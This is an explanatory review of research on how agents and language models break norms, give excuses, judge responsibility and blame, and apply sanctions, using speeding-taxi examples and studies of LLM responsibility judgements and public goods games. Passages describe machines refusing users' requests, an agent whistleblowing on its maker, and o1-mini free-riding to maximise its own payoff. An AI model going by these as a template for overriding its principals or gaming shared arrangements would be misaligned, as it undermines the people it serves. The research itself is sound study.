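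Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, argue that breaking a norm can be a duty. Suppose a park has a "no vehicles" sign to keep visitors safe, and a visitor has a heart attack. An ambulance driver who stopped at the sign would defeat its purpose. The duty applies only when following the norm would lead fairly directly to a harm the agent could foresee. Without this limit, an agent could justify breaking almost any norm by pointing to some remote consequence of following it.

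They also propose three tests for an agent's reasons, adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If a driverless car crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision, one can ask whether a collision was really about to happen, whether the car believed so, and whether the manoeuvre was wise in that traffic. The car could pass the first two tests but fail the third by risking several head-on crashes to avoid a small bump.

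Singh and Singh compared their categories with court cases instead of invented stories, reasoning that courts examine difficult cases at length and with real stakes. In a 1910 case, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a stranger's dock, and the Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified it. The researchers found no case that centred on speeding to hospital, probably because officials overlook it when nobody gets hurt. They expect less tolerance if the driver harms someone on the way.

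### What impartial people would allow

Value-based reasoning that allows a driver to cross an empty lane also seems to allow the hurried taxi to speed. The taxi's road is empty, so speeding gets the passenger there sooner with almost no added danger to anyone. Yet Slavkovik and colleagues count it as unjustifiable. A designer could add respect for the law to the list of values, but that would also count against crossing the lane.

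A test from moral philosophy handles this case better. In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, Gert sets out two steps for judging a violation. The first is to describe it only by its morally relevant features, using ten questions, such as which rule the agent broke, what harms the violation caused or prevented, whether there was a better alternative, and whether it was an emergency. The second is to compare what would happen if everyone knew they were allowed to commit this kind of violation with what would happen if everyone knew they were not.

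If all drivers knew they could speed whenever they were in a hurry and thought the road was empty, many would misjudge the road and some would kill people. If they knew they could speed when carrying a dying passenger, a few might fake emergencies, but most drivers would rarely be in that situation. The test also exposes special pleading, since a taxi company that accepts speeding by its own cars must accept it from its rivals in the same circumstances.

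Slavkovik and colleagues use Gert's distinction between three kinds of violation. A violation is strongly justifiable if all impartial people would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. They classify the violation as strongly justifiable in the emergency case, and as unjustifiable in the cases of the hurried taxi and the rich owner.

The case of a passenger with a broken arm is harder to classify. Impartial people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether speeding is justified, because they rank pain and risk differently or have different beliefs about how other drivers would react. Gert traces disagreement about speed limits themselves to how people rank a small loss of freedom for millions against fewer deaths. He also warns that a system that mechanically produced correct moral answers would be dangerous, because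 some problems have several acceptable answers. A program could use his test to rule out bad justifications, but someone would still have to choose a policy for weakly justifiable cases.

### Kinds of excuse

Excuses also vary. Boella, Broersen and colleagues (2009) distinguish five kinds, all of which a speeding taxi could offer:

| Kind of excuse | Example |
|---|---|
| Epistemic (lack of knowledge) | Snow covered the sign. |
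| Power-based (lack of ability) | The brakes failed on a hill. |
| Norm-based (another norm took priority) | An officer had ordered the taxi to clear the area quickly. |
| Counts-as (a different reading of what the norm covers) | The taxi treated a service road as outside the 50 zone. |
| Social (others do the same) | Everyone here drives at 55. |

Slavkovik and colleagues judge an excuse by whether it preserves other agents' trust, and suggest that norm-based excuses do this better than counts-as ones. This seems reasonable, since a taxi that speeds to obey a more important rule is still guided by rules. Gert's list of excuses, as they report it, consists of limited knowledge, duress, lack of time and institutional pressure.

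The procedure classifies any violation with a valid excuse as unintentional. This fits the snow and the brakes, but a taxi that speeds because of an officer's order, a hijacker's threat or the local custom does so intentionally. If the institution accepts these arguments as excuses, it records deliberate violations as unintentional. If it treats the order or the threat as a justification, the violation becomes an exception, and there may be no fine at all. How the institution resolves the disagreement over whether duress is an excuse or a justification could therefore determine whether someone is fined.

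In the path model of blame, people judge whether an act was intentional before they consider the reasons for it. The procedure does almost the reverse, inferring intention from the kind of argument offered. If a taxi speeds because its map is wrong but its software cannot report the error, the procedure classifies the case as direct disobedience, which is intentional by definition. A person who noticed the taxi driving at a steady 70, the limit on the next road, might guess that the speeding was a mistake.

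### Machines that refuse and machines that protest

An artificial agent can also disobey its user. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails because doing so would be wrong, which they call conscientious objection. This isn't a separate type among the four, because the assistant isn't trying to change a norm. Its refusal would be an exception if the institution accepted its moral argument, and direct disobedience otherwise.

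They argue that a machine must give reasons for refusing, and that users should be able to override some refusals. Users could override an objection that an act is illegal or unethical if they understood that it would break a norm and accepted liability, but not a refusal to do something impossible or dangerous to others. Taken literally, this would let the assistant's user insist on the phishing emails. The proposal requires a dialogue first, but that might not help the people who receive the emails.

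Violations are also harder to record when a person overrides the machine. In another example, a self-driving taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn, and a passenger who needs to get to hospital forces it to. The procedure for classifying violations records only one actor per event, so it can't include both the passenger who decided on the turn and the taxi that made it.

Protest by machines is a more distant prospect. Singh and Singh imagine a driverless car blocking a foreign dignitary's path over human-rights violations, but they consider protest beyond current multi-agent systems because it requires understanding a society's history. For now, civil disobedience mostly involves people protesting rules that machines enforce. Regimentation can easily suppress such protest, for example if a platform's moderator blocks activists' images before anyone sees them.

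### Where the sorting fails

The most obvious weakness is that agents can lie. An argument can pass the check because no reliable evidence contradicts it, so a passenger who invents chest pains may save the taxi a fine. A policy could require proof, but then some real emergencies would fail the check. The institution could also use inverse planning to test whether a stated reason fits the agent's behaviour.

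A violation is classed as direct disobedience by default when evidence or agreement is lacking. The category can therefore include a driver whose emergency left no evidence, or one whose emergency was not on the city's list of grounds for a waiver. A high count of direct disobedience would not show that drivers are selfish. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an infallible institution, and they leave the right to contest its decisions for future work. The omission is serious because the institution also judges arguments against its own norms. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that a sanction is waived only if the authorities agree that the violation was justified, which they often did not do for dissidents such as Gandhi and Mandela.

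Secret protest doesn't fit the scheme either. The most widely accepted account of civil disobedience, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, requires protesters to act publicly and accept the legal consequences. Slavkovik and colleagues adopt both conditions, but many philosophers reject one or both. Some count Edward Snowden as a civil disobedient because he took responsibility after secretly leaking documents about American surveillance. The procedure would probably classify his leak as direct disobedience at first, and coming forward would change that only if he also accepted punishment. Edyvane and Kulenovic, in *Disruptive Disobedience*, propose a new category for anonymous resistance, such as politically motivated hacking, because it fits the traditional account so badly. An institution that records only open protest may miss objections from the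 people with the most to fear from punishment.

Slavkovik and colleagues leave out whistleblowing because, they say, it specifically concerns privacy and would distract from a general procedure. But the procedure has to classify every violation it detects, so it would classify an anonymous leak as direct disobedience unless the institution accepted a justification for it.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat whistleblowing separately in a later paper, *Whistleblowing and the machine*. Whistleblowers can remain anonymous, and they want an investigation into wrongdoing, not an end to secrecy rules. The paper sketches a procedure to protect an artificial agent that reports its maker through an authorised channel. It doesn't count reports about users as whistleblowing, so a taxi that informed on its passenger would raise a question of confidentiality instead. *Charting Dissent* likewise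 argues that whistleblowing is neither civil disobedience nor conscientious objection.

Nobody has tested the four types empirically. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that, at this stage, building a toy system for a narrow domain would have taught them no more about the scheme's weaknesses than analysing it did. This is a fair reason not to build one, but a useful test wouldn't need a working system. Researchers could ask people to sort descriptions of violations and choose a response to each, then compare their answers with the procedure's. The descriptions could include a troll who claims to be protesting and a driver who cannot prove an emergency, since people seem most likely to disagree with the procedure on these cases.

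## Judging responsibility and blame

Violations of the same type can deserve different amounts of blame. One driver speeds along an empty street to save time, and another speeds past a school at closing time for the same reason. Both disobey directly, but most people would blame the second driver more. To judge blame, a program has to use the facts of an act to estimate how much blame it deserves.

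Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, built a program that does this with hand-written rules, based on the theories of Weiner and Shaver. Its input is what agents do and what they tell one another. It also has background knowledge of what each action leads to and who has authority over whom. Its reasoning has four parts:

1. Cause: whose action produced the harm?
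2. Coercion: did someone with more power force that person to act? If so, some or all of the responsibility moves to whoever applied the force.
3. Degree of responsibility: did the responsible person intend the harm, and foresee it?
4. Blame: how bad was the outcome, given that degree of responsibility?

Much of the evidence about what people know and want comes from conversation. If a soldier tells an officer that there are people in a building, the program infers that both know it. An order is evidence that the speaker intends what was ordered, and if the speaker outranks the listener, the listener is also obliged to obey. The program drops these inferences if contrary evidence appears. It assumes that people tell the truth, which is risky in disputes about blame.

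An order can force someone to act without forcing the harm. In Mao and Gratch's example, a troop has to support another unit and can send one squad or two. Sending two splits the troop and weakens it. If the lieutenant orders the sergeant to send two squads, the order forces the split. If the lieutenant only orders the sergeant to send support, the sergeant can avoid the split by sending one squad, and so is responsible for the split if two are sent.

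Mao and Gratch report that, in their experiments, the program predicted people's judgements and drew the same inferences as most people. But it doesn't account for excuses and justifications. It would assign the same blame for the damage to a driver who rams a barrier for fun and one who does it to get a dying passenger to hospital. Its output is therefore closer to responsibility weighted by harm than to blame.

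### One strike, three soldiers

An example from Yu and colleagues shows why a program needs several factors. During an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike and lets the platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings, A and B. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside A. The platoon leader knows but orders a strike on A anyway. The soldier who carries out the order also knows, and the strike injures the workers.

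A measure based only on causes cannot separate the three. Mao and Gratch discuss one that Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004:

> degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person's act. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. The general, the platoon leader and the soldier each have a responsibility of 1 for the strike, because the workers would have been safe if the general had given no order, the platoon leader had chosen B or the soldier had held fire.

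Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame also accounts for beliefs by averaging responsibility over the situations the agent considers possible. It assigns no blame to a general who is certain that both buildings are empty, but it still gives the platoon leader and the soldier the same score. Mao and Gratch object that the measure leaves out intention and freedom of choice.

Yu and colleagues use five factors. Applied to the artillery strike, they give roughly this result:

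| Factor | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention: acted deliberately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntariness: acted free of orders and pressure | Yes | Free to choose the building | No |
| Foreknowledge: knew of the danger, or should have | No, unless a general ought to check first | Yes | Yes |
| Controllability: had the practical means to prevent the harm | Could have named building B | Could have chosen building B | Could only have refused or objected |
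| Obligation: had a duty to prevent the harm | Yes, as commander | Yes, as the officer choosing the target | Weaker |

Intention here covers only the act, so all three acted intentionally even if none wanted to hurt anyone. All five factors apply to the platoon leader, who deserves the most blame. The general freely started the operation and had a duty of care, which are reasons to assign some responsibility, but did not know about the workers, which reduces the blame. The soldier knew about them and fired, but was under orders. People could reasonably disagree about whether the general or the soldier deserves more blame.

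Small changes to the story can make responsibility much harder to judge. Suppose the general had named building A. The general, the only person free to choose, would then have known nothing about the workers, and the two who knew would have been under orders. A program that simply passed responsibility up the chain of command would hold the general responsible for a harm the general could not foresee. A person might instead blame the platoon leader for not mentioning the workers.

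### How closely language models match expert judgements

Yu and colleagues turned stories like this one into a test of 7,639 questions. About five-eighths of the questions use invented scenarios of eight kinds, including drownings, laboratory accidents and military strikes. The rest come from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each question asks how responsible one person is, or how much that person is to blame, and the possible answers are no, low, medium and high. Two experts in social psychology supplied the human answers, in English and Chinese.

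The researchers tested 32 language models, each with four kinds of prompt. Grok-4.3 did best on average, giving the same answer as the experts 58.00% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.627. The rank correlation measures how closely a model's ordering of the people in a story matches the experts' ordering, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same).

A model can rank people's blame well and still get the levels wrong. Suppose the experts rate the platoon leader's blame as high, the soldier's as medium and the general's as low, while a model answers medium, low and no blame. None of its answers match the experts', but its rank correlation with them is 1. The order depends mostly on differences between people in the same story, such as who knew about the workers, while the level also depends on where the judge draws the line between "medium" and "high". A model that is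 consistently more lenient than the experts will therefore often get the level wrong.

On average, the 32 models matched the experts' answers more often on responsibility (43.10%) than on blame (39.82%), although they were slightly better at ranking people by blame. Yu and colleagues suggest that setting an exact level of blame requires finer judgements about severity and mitigating circumstances. A simpler explanation is that the experts answered "high" more often for responsibility. A program that always gave the most common answer would match about 41% of their answers on responsibility but only about 31% on blame. The average model did only about 2 percentage points better than this program on responsibility, but about 9 points better on blame.

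Chains of command were especially difficult. Grok-4.3's rank correlation for responsibility was 0.665 in stories where nobody commanded or supervised anyone else, but 0.320 in stories where someone did, like the artillery strike. Its correlation for blame fell less, from 0.757 to about 0.65. Identifying who behaved badly may be easier for models than dividing responsibility between someone who gives an order and someone who carries it out.

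Knowing the five factors is not enough either. The researchers gave a hand-written rule, inspired by Mao and Gratch's work, the correct value of every factor. It matched 46.91% of the experts' judgements of blame but only 33.52% of their judgements of responsibility, worse than always giving the most common answer. In stories where one person has to answer for another, such as a parent for a child, its ranking of responsibility tended to be the reverse of the experts' (−0.252). The rule is crude, but its poor results suggest that combining the factors is a large part of the problem.

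Prompting the models to consider the factors raised their average accuracy only slightly, from 40.45% to 41.93%. Telling them to reason step by step raised it to 43.13%.

Explicit rules helped more in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025), which concerns judgements of cause. These judgements matter here because norms influence them. In an example from *MoCa* (2023), a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is on it when Billy, who is not allowed to get on, climbs up too, and it breaks under their combined weight. Both children contributed equally, but people tend to say that Billy caused it to break. A program that establishes the cause first and looks for violations afterwards would miss the norm's influence on the judgement of cause.

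Zhang and colleagues had a language model identify the events in a story and judge whether each was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, broke a norm, or was a knowing act or omission. A fixed procedure then combined these judgments into a yes-or-no answer. On 1,093 questions, the method raised GPT-4's agreement with the human answers from 63.77% to 71.82%. The test favours the method somewhat, because GPT-4o wrote 930 of the stories by reworking older ones, and the researchers checked that their own procedure gave the listed answer for each. But agreement also rose on 187 original questions from earlier human experiments, from 66.84% to 75.51%.

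### Whether two experts can stand for people

The two experts worked independently, without knowing the researchers' hypotheses or seeing any model's answers. The experts gave the same answer 86.8% of the time before the researchers removed any questions. The best model's 58.00% is therefore well below what a second expert would achieve.

But the experts may agree with each other more than ordinary people would. They had similar training and the same written instructions, which told them to consider knowledge, control and duty, and to answer "medium" when these factors limited someone's responsibility. So their answers partly reflect the theory that the study uses to explain them. The researchers also dropped the 1,161 questions on which the experts disagreed, so the hardest cases are probably missing.

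People often disagree in their causal judgements. On the older yes-or-no causal questions that Zhang and colleagues used, the average person matched the majority's answer only 69.60% of the time, partly because the scoring treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote. A model that matches the majority more often is better than most individuals at predicting the group's view, but this does not make it a better judge. On closely divided questions, it would be more informative to test whether a model can predict the split.

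### Reading and altering the five factors

Yu and colleagues also looked for the five factors inside five models. As a language model processes a story, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple formula for predicting one fact about the story from this list, such as whether a person in it acted intentionally. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If a probe works on stories that were not used to set its weights, the hidden state contains information about that fact.

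For the invented scenarios, the researchers set the probes' weights using seven kinds of story and tested the probes on the eighth. In the three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the probes for intention and obligation approached 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for foreknowledge, and it varied more between models for voluntariness and controllability. When the researchers scrambled the labels used to set the weights, accuracy fell to about 50%. In most layers of the three larger models, the probes also beat a classifier that used only the spelling of the text. The information was available before the models began to write out their reasoning.

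This alone would not show that the models use the information, because a hidden state could contain a fact that has no effect on the answer. The researchers therefore pushed the hidden state along the direction that a probe used to distinguish, for example, obligation from its absence, just before the model gave its answer. A push towards obligation should make the model assign more responsibility or blame, and a push away from it should make the model assign less. To pass the test, a push had to have the expected effect on more than half of the questions, both on its own and when compared with a random push of the same size and with one based on scrambled labels.

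Intention and obligation had the most consistent effects, passing in all five models for both responsibility and blame at layers 60% and 80% of the way through the model. Foreknowledge affected both kinds of judgement in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability passed least often. At the 60% point, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, factor and judgement passed, compared with 6 at the 20% point. Altering the hidden state earlier, at the end of the question, had less consistent effects.

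This is better evidence about which considerations affect the models' judgments than matching people's answers would be. But the test checks only whether each factor generally raises or lowers blame as expected, not whether duty affects their judgments more when an act was unintentional, as the path model predicts.

All five models were small, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, matched the experts on only about 14% of responsibility questions, which is worse than random guessing, and its rankings were almost unrelated to theirs. Yet intention and obligation passed the test in this model too. A model can therefore contain the right considerations and respond to them in the right direction, but produce very poor judgements. The findings may not apply to larger models such as Grok-4.3, which the researchers did not probe.

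### Responsible but not at fault

People can hold someone responsible without blaming them. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested this in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* with stories about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B has damaged their health by drinking heavily, taking drugs, smoking or eating badly. The researchers asked 12 language models questions from an earlier study of people. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 versions in total.

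The models and people gave almost the same ratings for Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour itself, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. Both averages are near the top of the scale, where agreement is easier. The models that used extended reasoning also stayed close to people on whether Patient B was responsible for the illness and for missing out on the kidney, but the other models gave lower ratings.

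In another set of stories, people and models judged whether it was Patient B's own fault for not receiving the kidney. Models agreed much less than people did, whether or not they used extended reasoning. They were also less likely to act on their judgements. When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose Patient A. Models that used extended reasoning chose Patient A only 9.4% of the time and the others 24.7%, and most models chose to decide at random instead. On a seven-point scale, models rated a decision based on Patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 compared with 3.9).

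When a model rated Patient B as highly responsible but still chose at random, its written reasoning usually mentioned that responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. Someone who believes that hospitals should never punish patients for their habits would reason in the same way. The models therefore judged who was responsible much as most people in this study did, but differed on what should follow from it.

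People and the models also treated ignorance differently. When the story specified that Patient B had no way of learning about the risks, people's ratings barely changed, while the models assigned much less responsibility and fault. The models were about as lenient when a person or an AI system had wrongly told Patient B that the habit was safe. Their ratings fit the theory of blame better than people's did, since the theory counts unavoidable ignorance as an excuse. However, people may not have believed the story, because it is hard to imagine a heavy smoker who could not have heard that smoking is harmful.

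The human sample was mostly Western and educated, and people elsewhere may have different views about what patients deserve. The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. For example, Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to Patient A.

### Harmful and helpful side effects

People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is good, even if the person who causes it has the same attitude in both cases. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect, and the theories of blame do not obviously predict it. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. In other stories, the person knows about a good side effect and is just as indifferent to it.

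Spellman argues that people's judgements of intention and harm influence each other. If people's view of the harm does affect whether they judge an act intentional, that is a problem for any program that classifies an act as intentional or not before it assesses how bad the act was.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) looked for the effect in language models. It compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with fine-tuned versions of the same models, which were trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Each model read 80 stories, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones, and rated how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10. The researchers collected 283 answers per story, using a single wording. They compared these with ratings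 from an earlier study, in which 22 people had rated 20 of the stories.

| | Harmful | Helpful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B, pretrained | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
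| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |

Fine-tuning strengthened the effect in every model. Raimondi and colleagues argue that text written by people already contains the asymmetry, and that fine-tuning amplifies it by training models to give consistent answers that people like. However, models that have only learned to predict text often answer questions poorly. Their similar ratings for harmful and helpful side effects may mean that the stories barely affected their ratings, rather than that they judged both kinds impartially.

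The researchers then tried to remove the effect. They ran the same story through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model, replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state at one layer with the pretrained model's, and let the fine-tuned model finish. At the best layer, the difference between harmful and helpful side effects fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in Gemma. They conclude that the effect is located in a few middle and later layers.

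Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because replacing the hidden state at one layer discards everything the fine-tuned model has computed up to that point. The effect could therefore have arisen earlier. The replacement also undid other results of fine-tuning. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, most of the way back to the pretrained model's 42.6%. The experiment does show that the asymmetry depends on changes fine-tuning made to the model's processing.

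### When a human pattern is worth copying

Whether a model should reproduce the Knobe effect depends on the model's purpose. Mao and Gratch distinguish descriptive models, which should agree with people's everyday judgements, from normative ones, which should follow defensible principles. A taxi company that wants to predict how the public will react to an accident needs a descriptive model, and leaving out the Knobe effect would make its predictions worse. A program that helps decide whether someone broke a rule intentionally has to meet the normative standard. Mao and Gratch cite Kant's view that the same standards of responsibility should apply to good and bad acts, which would rule out the Knobe effect.

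But the asymmetry may be justified. Bill knows the gadget will kill babies, so to release it he has to disregard a strong reason not to. Someone whose product will help people as a side effect has no such reason to disregard. If calling a side effect "intentional" partly means that the person knowingly overrode a reason against it, people are right to treat the two cases differently. A program that treated them alike would then be using a different concept of intention, and its users might misunderstand its verdicts.

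Even as descriptions of people, the fine-tuned models had mixed results. Llama and Mistral showed an effect about half the size of the human one, and they rated helpful side effects as much more intentional than people did. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma's ratings of harmful and helpful side effects differed by 6.07, almost twice the human figure. The smallest Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, came closest to people, averaging 7.76 for harmful side effects and 4.68 for helpful ones. A larger model that exaggerates the effect would predict more outrage at a harmful side effect than people feel and, as a judge, would find intentional wrongdoing more often than they do.

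## Responding to a violation with sanctions and reports

After judging a violation, an agent has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a driverless taxi records another company's taxi speeding past a school. It could ignore the violation, ask the other taxi why it was speeding, warn it that the limit is lower there, or report it to the city. It could also punish the other taxi directly, for example by refusing to swap passengers with it, or vote to exclude it from a shared booking network. Or it could forgive the violation, which means still counting the act as wrong but giving up its claim to a response. Asking makes the most sense when the motive is unclear, and reporting makes the most sense when the agent has no authority to punish.

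A sanction can deter future violations, compensate whoever was harmed, or inform others that the norm exists. These aims often require different sanctions. If speeding saves a company €10 per trip and the city catches one speeding trip in twenty, a fine has to exceed €200 to make speeding unprofitable. Compensation depends on the damage, so a speeding trip that harmed nobody requires none. A private payment can fully compensate a victim without informing other drivers of the norm.

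Sanctions can also contain an agent that they cannot deter. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed protocol for knowledge bases that software agents edit together, escalates sanctions from warnings to limits on how often an agent can contribute, then loss of privileges and finally a ban. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions cannot learn from a warning, but limiting how often it contributes still reduces the damage it can do. The protocol also notifies the agent's operator, who can remember the violation and fix the agent. A ban contains an agent most reliably but leaves it no chance to make amends.

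### Sanctions in a program

NPL(s), the programming language in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, stores sanctions separately from norms. Several norms can therefore share one sanction, and the same violation can have different consequences in different circumstances. A short example program works like this:

1. A norm gives an agent called Alice three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline, the program consults a sanction rule.
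2. The rule imposes a fine of 20 unless Alice has an emergency.
3. The fine activates a second norm, which gives an agent called Bob two seconds to collect it. A multiplier of 10 raises the amount to 200.
4. If Bob misses his deadline, another sanction rule calls for his removal from the system.

Bob's rule has no exception for emergencies, so he would lose his place even if he had a good excuse. The language only determines which sanctions are due. Either an agent applies them or the environment does automatically, as when a red-light camera issues a fine.

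The researchers built the language into a BDI agent, an agent programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Their design divides enforcement into five jobs. A detector identifies conduct that a norm covers, and an evaluator decides whether it is a violation and which sanction fits, taking past sanctions into account. An executor applies the sanction. A controller checks whether the sanction changed anything, and a legislator revises the norms and sanctions if it didn't.

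The researchers applied the design to the control system of a laboratory plant that fills yoghurt bottles. If a valve's agent dispenses the wrong amount and its record is poor, the filling station's agent orders it to adjust its estimate of the flow. After three violations in a row, the valve has to run its cleaning procedure. After five, the plant's agent can stop sending orders to the station or call for a manual repair. These sanctions are closer to maintenance than to punishment, because a clogged valve has no motive that a sanction could deter. The researchers left out the controller and the legislator, so the agents could sanction each other but could not check whether the sanctions worked.

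### Revising fines while the system runs

Other researchers have automated the legislator's task of deciding how large sanctions should be. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz simulated cars on a two-lane ring road with a speed limit and a minimum safety distance. Each type of driver has a budget, the most it will pay to break a norm. The city's goals are short trips and few stationary cars.

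A supervising program records whether drivers obey each norm and whether traffic meets the city's goals. It uses these records to build a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one thing depends on others, and estimates whether obeying a norm helps in particular conditions, such as heavy traffic. If traffic isn't meeting the goals, the program decides whether drivers should violate each norm more or less often, and uses their budgets to choose new fines. In one population, divided equally among four types of driver, every driver had a reason to speed when the fine was 0, half did when it was 1, a quarter when it was 2 and none when it was 3.

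Universal obedience can make a system work worse, so the program does not just set the fines high enough to stop all violations. In the tests, it had to find a good enough combination of fines among 256, of which between 3 and 96 qualified, depending on the experiment. The most reliable of six search methods averaged at most about 12 revisions in any experiment, while the least reliable averaged 52 in the hardest one. However, the program had accurate estimates of the drivers' budgets, which never changed, whereas a real city would have to estimate them from behaviour.

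This approach treats a fine as a price. Two drivers could speed for the same reason and pay different amounts because one was in heavier traffic, and the program might lower a fine to encourage speeding. Setting fines this way may be good traffic management, but it has little to do with how much blame either driver deserves. The approach would also fail with the rich owner who speeds to show that fines don't matter, unless the city could set a fine above his budget.

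### Paying to punish

People often pay to punish others even when they could leave the punishment to someone else. Economists study this with public goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven language-model agents played 15 rounds of such a game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens, contributions to the pot grew by 60%, and the group shared the result equally. An agent got back only about 0.23 of a token for each token it contributed, so it earned most by contributing nothing while the others contributed.

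Before contributing, each agent chose one of two groups with separate pots. In one group, members could spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions after seeing what everyone had contributed. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target one. The other group had no sanctions. The prompts described the rules without telling the agents what to aim for.

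The researchers compared the results with a 2006 experiment on people:

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less. Their average contributions ranged from 5.4 to 12.6 tokens, compared with 13.7 to 18.7 for the four other models. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed at most a quarter of its tokens 69% of the time, and its written reasoning was that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. These were early reasoning models, so the result may not apply to current ones, and two of the five versions played only one game each.

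Llama's cooperation may not reflect respect for a norm either. In one explanation, it wrote that its contribution would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But each token it contributes lowers its own payoff unless rewards from other agents make up the loss. An agent that cooperates because it has misunderstood the payoffs could stop when someone corrects it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the models' preference for rewards raises doubts about whether they understand deterrence. But Llama and GPT-4o had hardly anyone to deter, because none of their agents contributed five tokens or fewer. Rewards also left the group's total unchanged, since each one moved a token from one agent to another, while each punishment destroyed four tokens, including the one spent on it.

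Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found stranger behaviour in a similar game with older models, the Qwen 2.5 family. Allowing punishment raised final-round contributions in human groups by about 12 tokens out of 20, but lowered them among the models by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Three of the six model sizes tended to punish the agents that had contributed more. With the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, each extra token an agent contributed was associated with about half a point more punishment. The largest model leaned towards punishing agents that had contributed less.

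People sometimes punish generous players too, often as revenge for earlier punishment. Revenge does not seem to explain the models' behaviour, because agents that had just received more punishment did not hand out noticeably more in the next round. Teo also renamed the sanction "deduction", "fee" or "points" while keeping its cost and effect the same. The name changed some models' contributions by several tokens, but no name consistently raised or lowered them. An agent that understood the sanction's purpose should have paid more attention to who received it than to its name.

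### Punishing those who don't punish

If punishing others leaves agents worse off, they have a reason to let someone else do it. In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem in a simulated "norms game", in which players can give up some of their own payoff to punish cheats. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* describes his conclusion that punishing cheats alone was too weak to sustain a norm. He added a metanorm, under which players also punish anyone who lets a cheat go unpunished. Bob's removal for failing to collect a fine is a programmed version of a metanorm.

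Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested metanorms with eight agents who ate out in two groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the expensive meal counted as cheating. The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies:

- Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until someone punishes them.
- Easy-going cooperators order the cheap meal and never punish.
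- Cooperator-punishers order the cheap meal and punish cheats.
- Moralists do the same, and also punish agents that fail to punish.

After each meal, an agent could switch to the strategy of a more successful one. When punishment took three or six tokens from its target for each token the punisher spent, reluctant cooperators disappeared and only the two punishing strategies survived. When the researchers let the language model, Llama 3 70B, decide what punishment cost, reluctant cooperators took over.

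The model chose meals exactly as its prompts required, so these results are little evidence of whether it would punish non-punishers without being told to. A fixed formula also set how likely agents were to switch strategies. The study is better evidence that a language model can carry out a punishment strategy described in English, and that the strategy's success depends on the penalties. The study is small, with only one run of ten meals for each setting.

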